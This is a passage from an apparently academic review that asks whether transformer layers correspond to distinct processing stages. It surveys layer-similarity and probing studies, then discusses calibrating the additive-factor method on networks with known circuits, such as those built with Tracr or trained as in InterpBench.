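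Some studies report clear boundaries. *CAST* (2025) found three blocks of layers, with similar activity inside each block and pronounced changes between them. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) also found three phases, in three models. In GPT-2, the similarity between successive layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network and 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half. When random numbers replaced the model's representations of words, the similarity was above 0.92 everywhere, so the phases don't come from geometry alone. But activity can start changing faster or slower without a new process beginning. In McClelland's cascade model, activation also changes quickly at first and then more slowly, without any boundary.

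Other recent results make it hard to assign each stage to its own layers:

- In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe's ability to identify the input word fell in the middle layers, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end.
- In Acevedo and colleagues' study, grammatical similarity was high at every layer, while similarity of meaning was low in the early layers and high in the central ones. The layers that carry the two kinds of information therefore overlap.
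- *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Each layer made an incremental contribution, and stages could overlap because different layers did similar work.
- *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found that harder tasks generally used more "active reasoning" layers, so the boundary after those layers depended on the task.

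The last result is encouraging for using layers to measure duration, because it suggests that some processes take more layers when there is more to do. It also means that experimenters can't apply a boundary found in one task to another.

On balance, there is good evidence that processing follows a rough order across layers, but little evidence of sharp boundaries. A rough order only weakly supports stages, because the processes in a cascade also become active in order. If additive effects already give some reason to believe in two stages, layer order can suggest which comes first.

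### Calibration on networks with a known design

Researchers who study the insides of networks face a similar problem, because they usually don't know the right answer either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit (the set of components that perform a task) for a real-world transformer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses one response, which is to test methods on networks with a known design.

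A program called Tracr can build a network with a known circuit by translating a simple algorithm directly into connection strengths. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that these networks are too unlike ordinary trained ones to be a fair test, and instead trains a network to follow the same algorithm. The training procedure copies the activity of chosen components from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and teaches the network to change its answer as the algorithm would. The finished network has a known circuit, but its connection strengths resemble those of an ordinary trained network.

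No one appears to have published a test of the additive-factor method on networks with known stages, such as the comparison suggested earlier. The existing test networks are unsuitable without changes because they are ordinary transformers, which take the same time on every input. A known circuit also shows which components exchange information, but not whether one process finishes before another begins.

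Training a network on data with a known structure doesn't provide known processing stages to check inferences against either. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained a transformer on artificial language. The trained network held the deepest information about the structure in its middle layers and refined its prediction in the later half. The researchers found this organisation in the network rather than building it in, so it can't be used to check whether a method infers stages correctly.

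The training method from *InterpBench* could be adapted to the recurrent networks that compare numbers. The experimenter would choose which units hold the quantities and which do the comparison, and set how early the comparison may start. Some networks could have no overlap, and others an overlap of two, four or eight cycles. Response times alone should not reveal an overlap that is the same in all four cells, but holding back the comparison units should. If that intervention failed to detect a built-in overlap of eight cycles, a negative result from an unknown network would be very weak evidence that its stages don't overlap.
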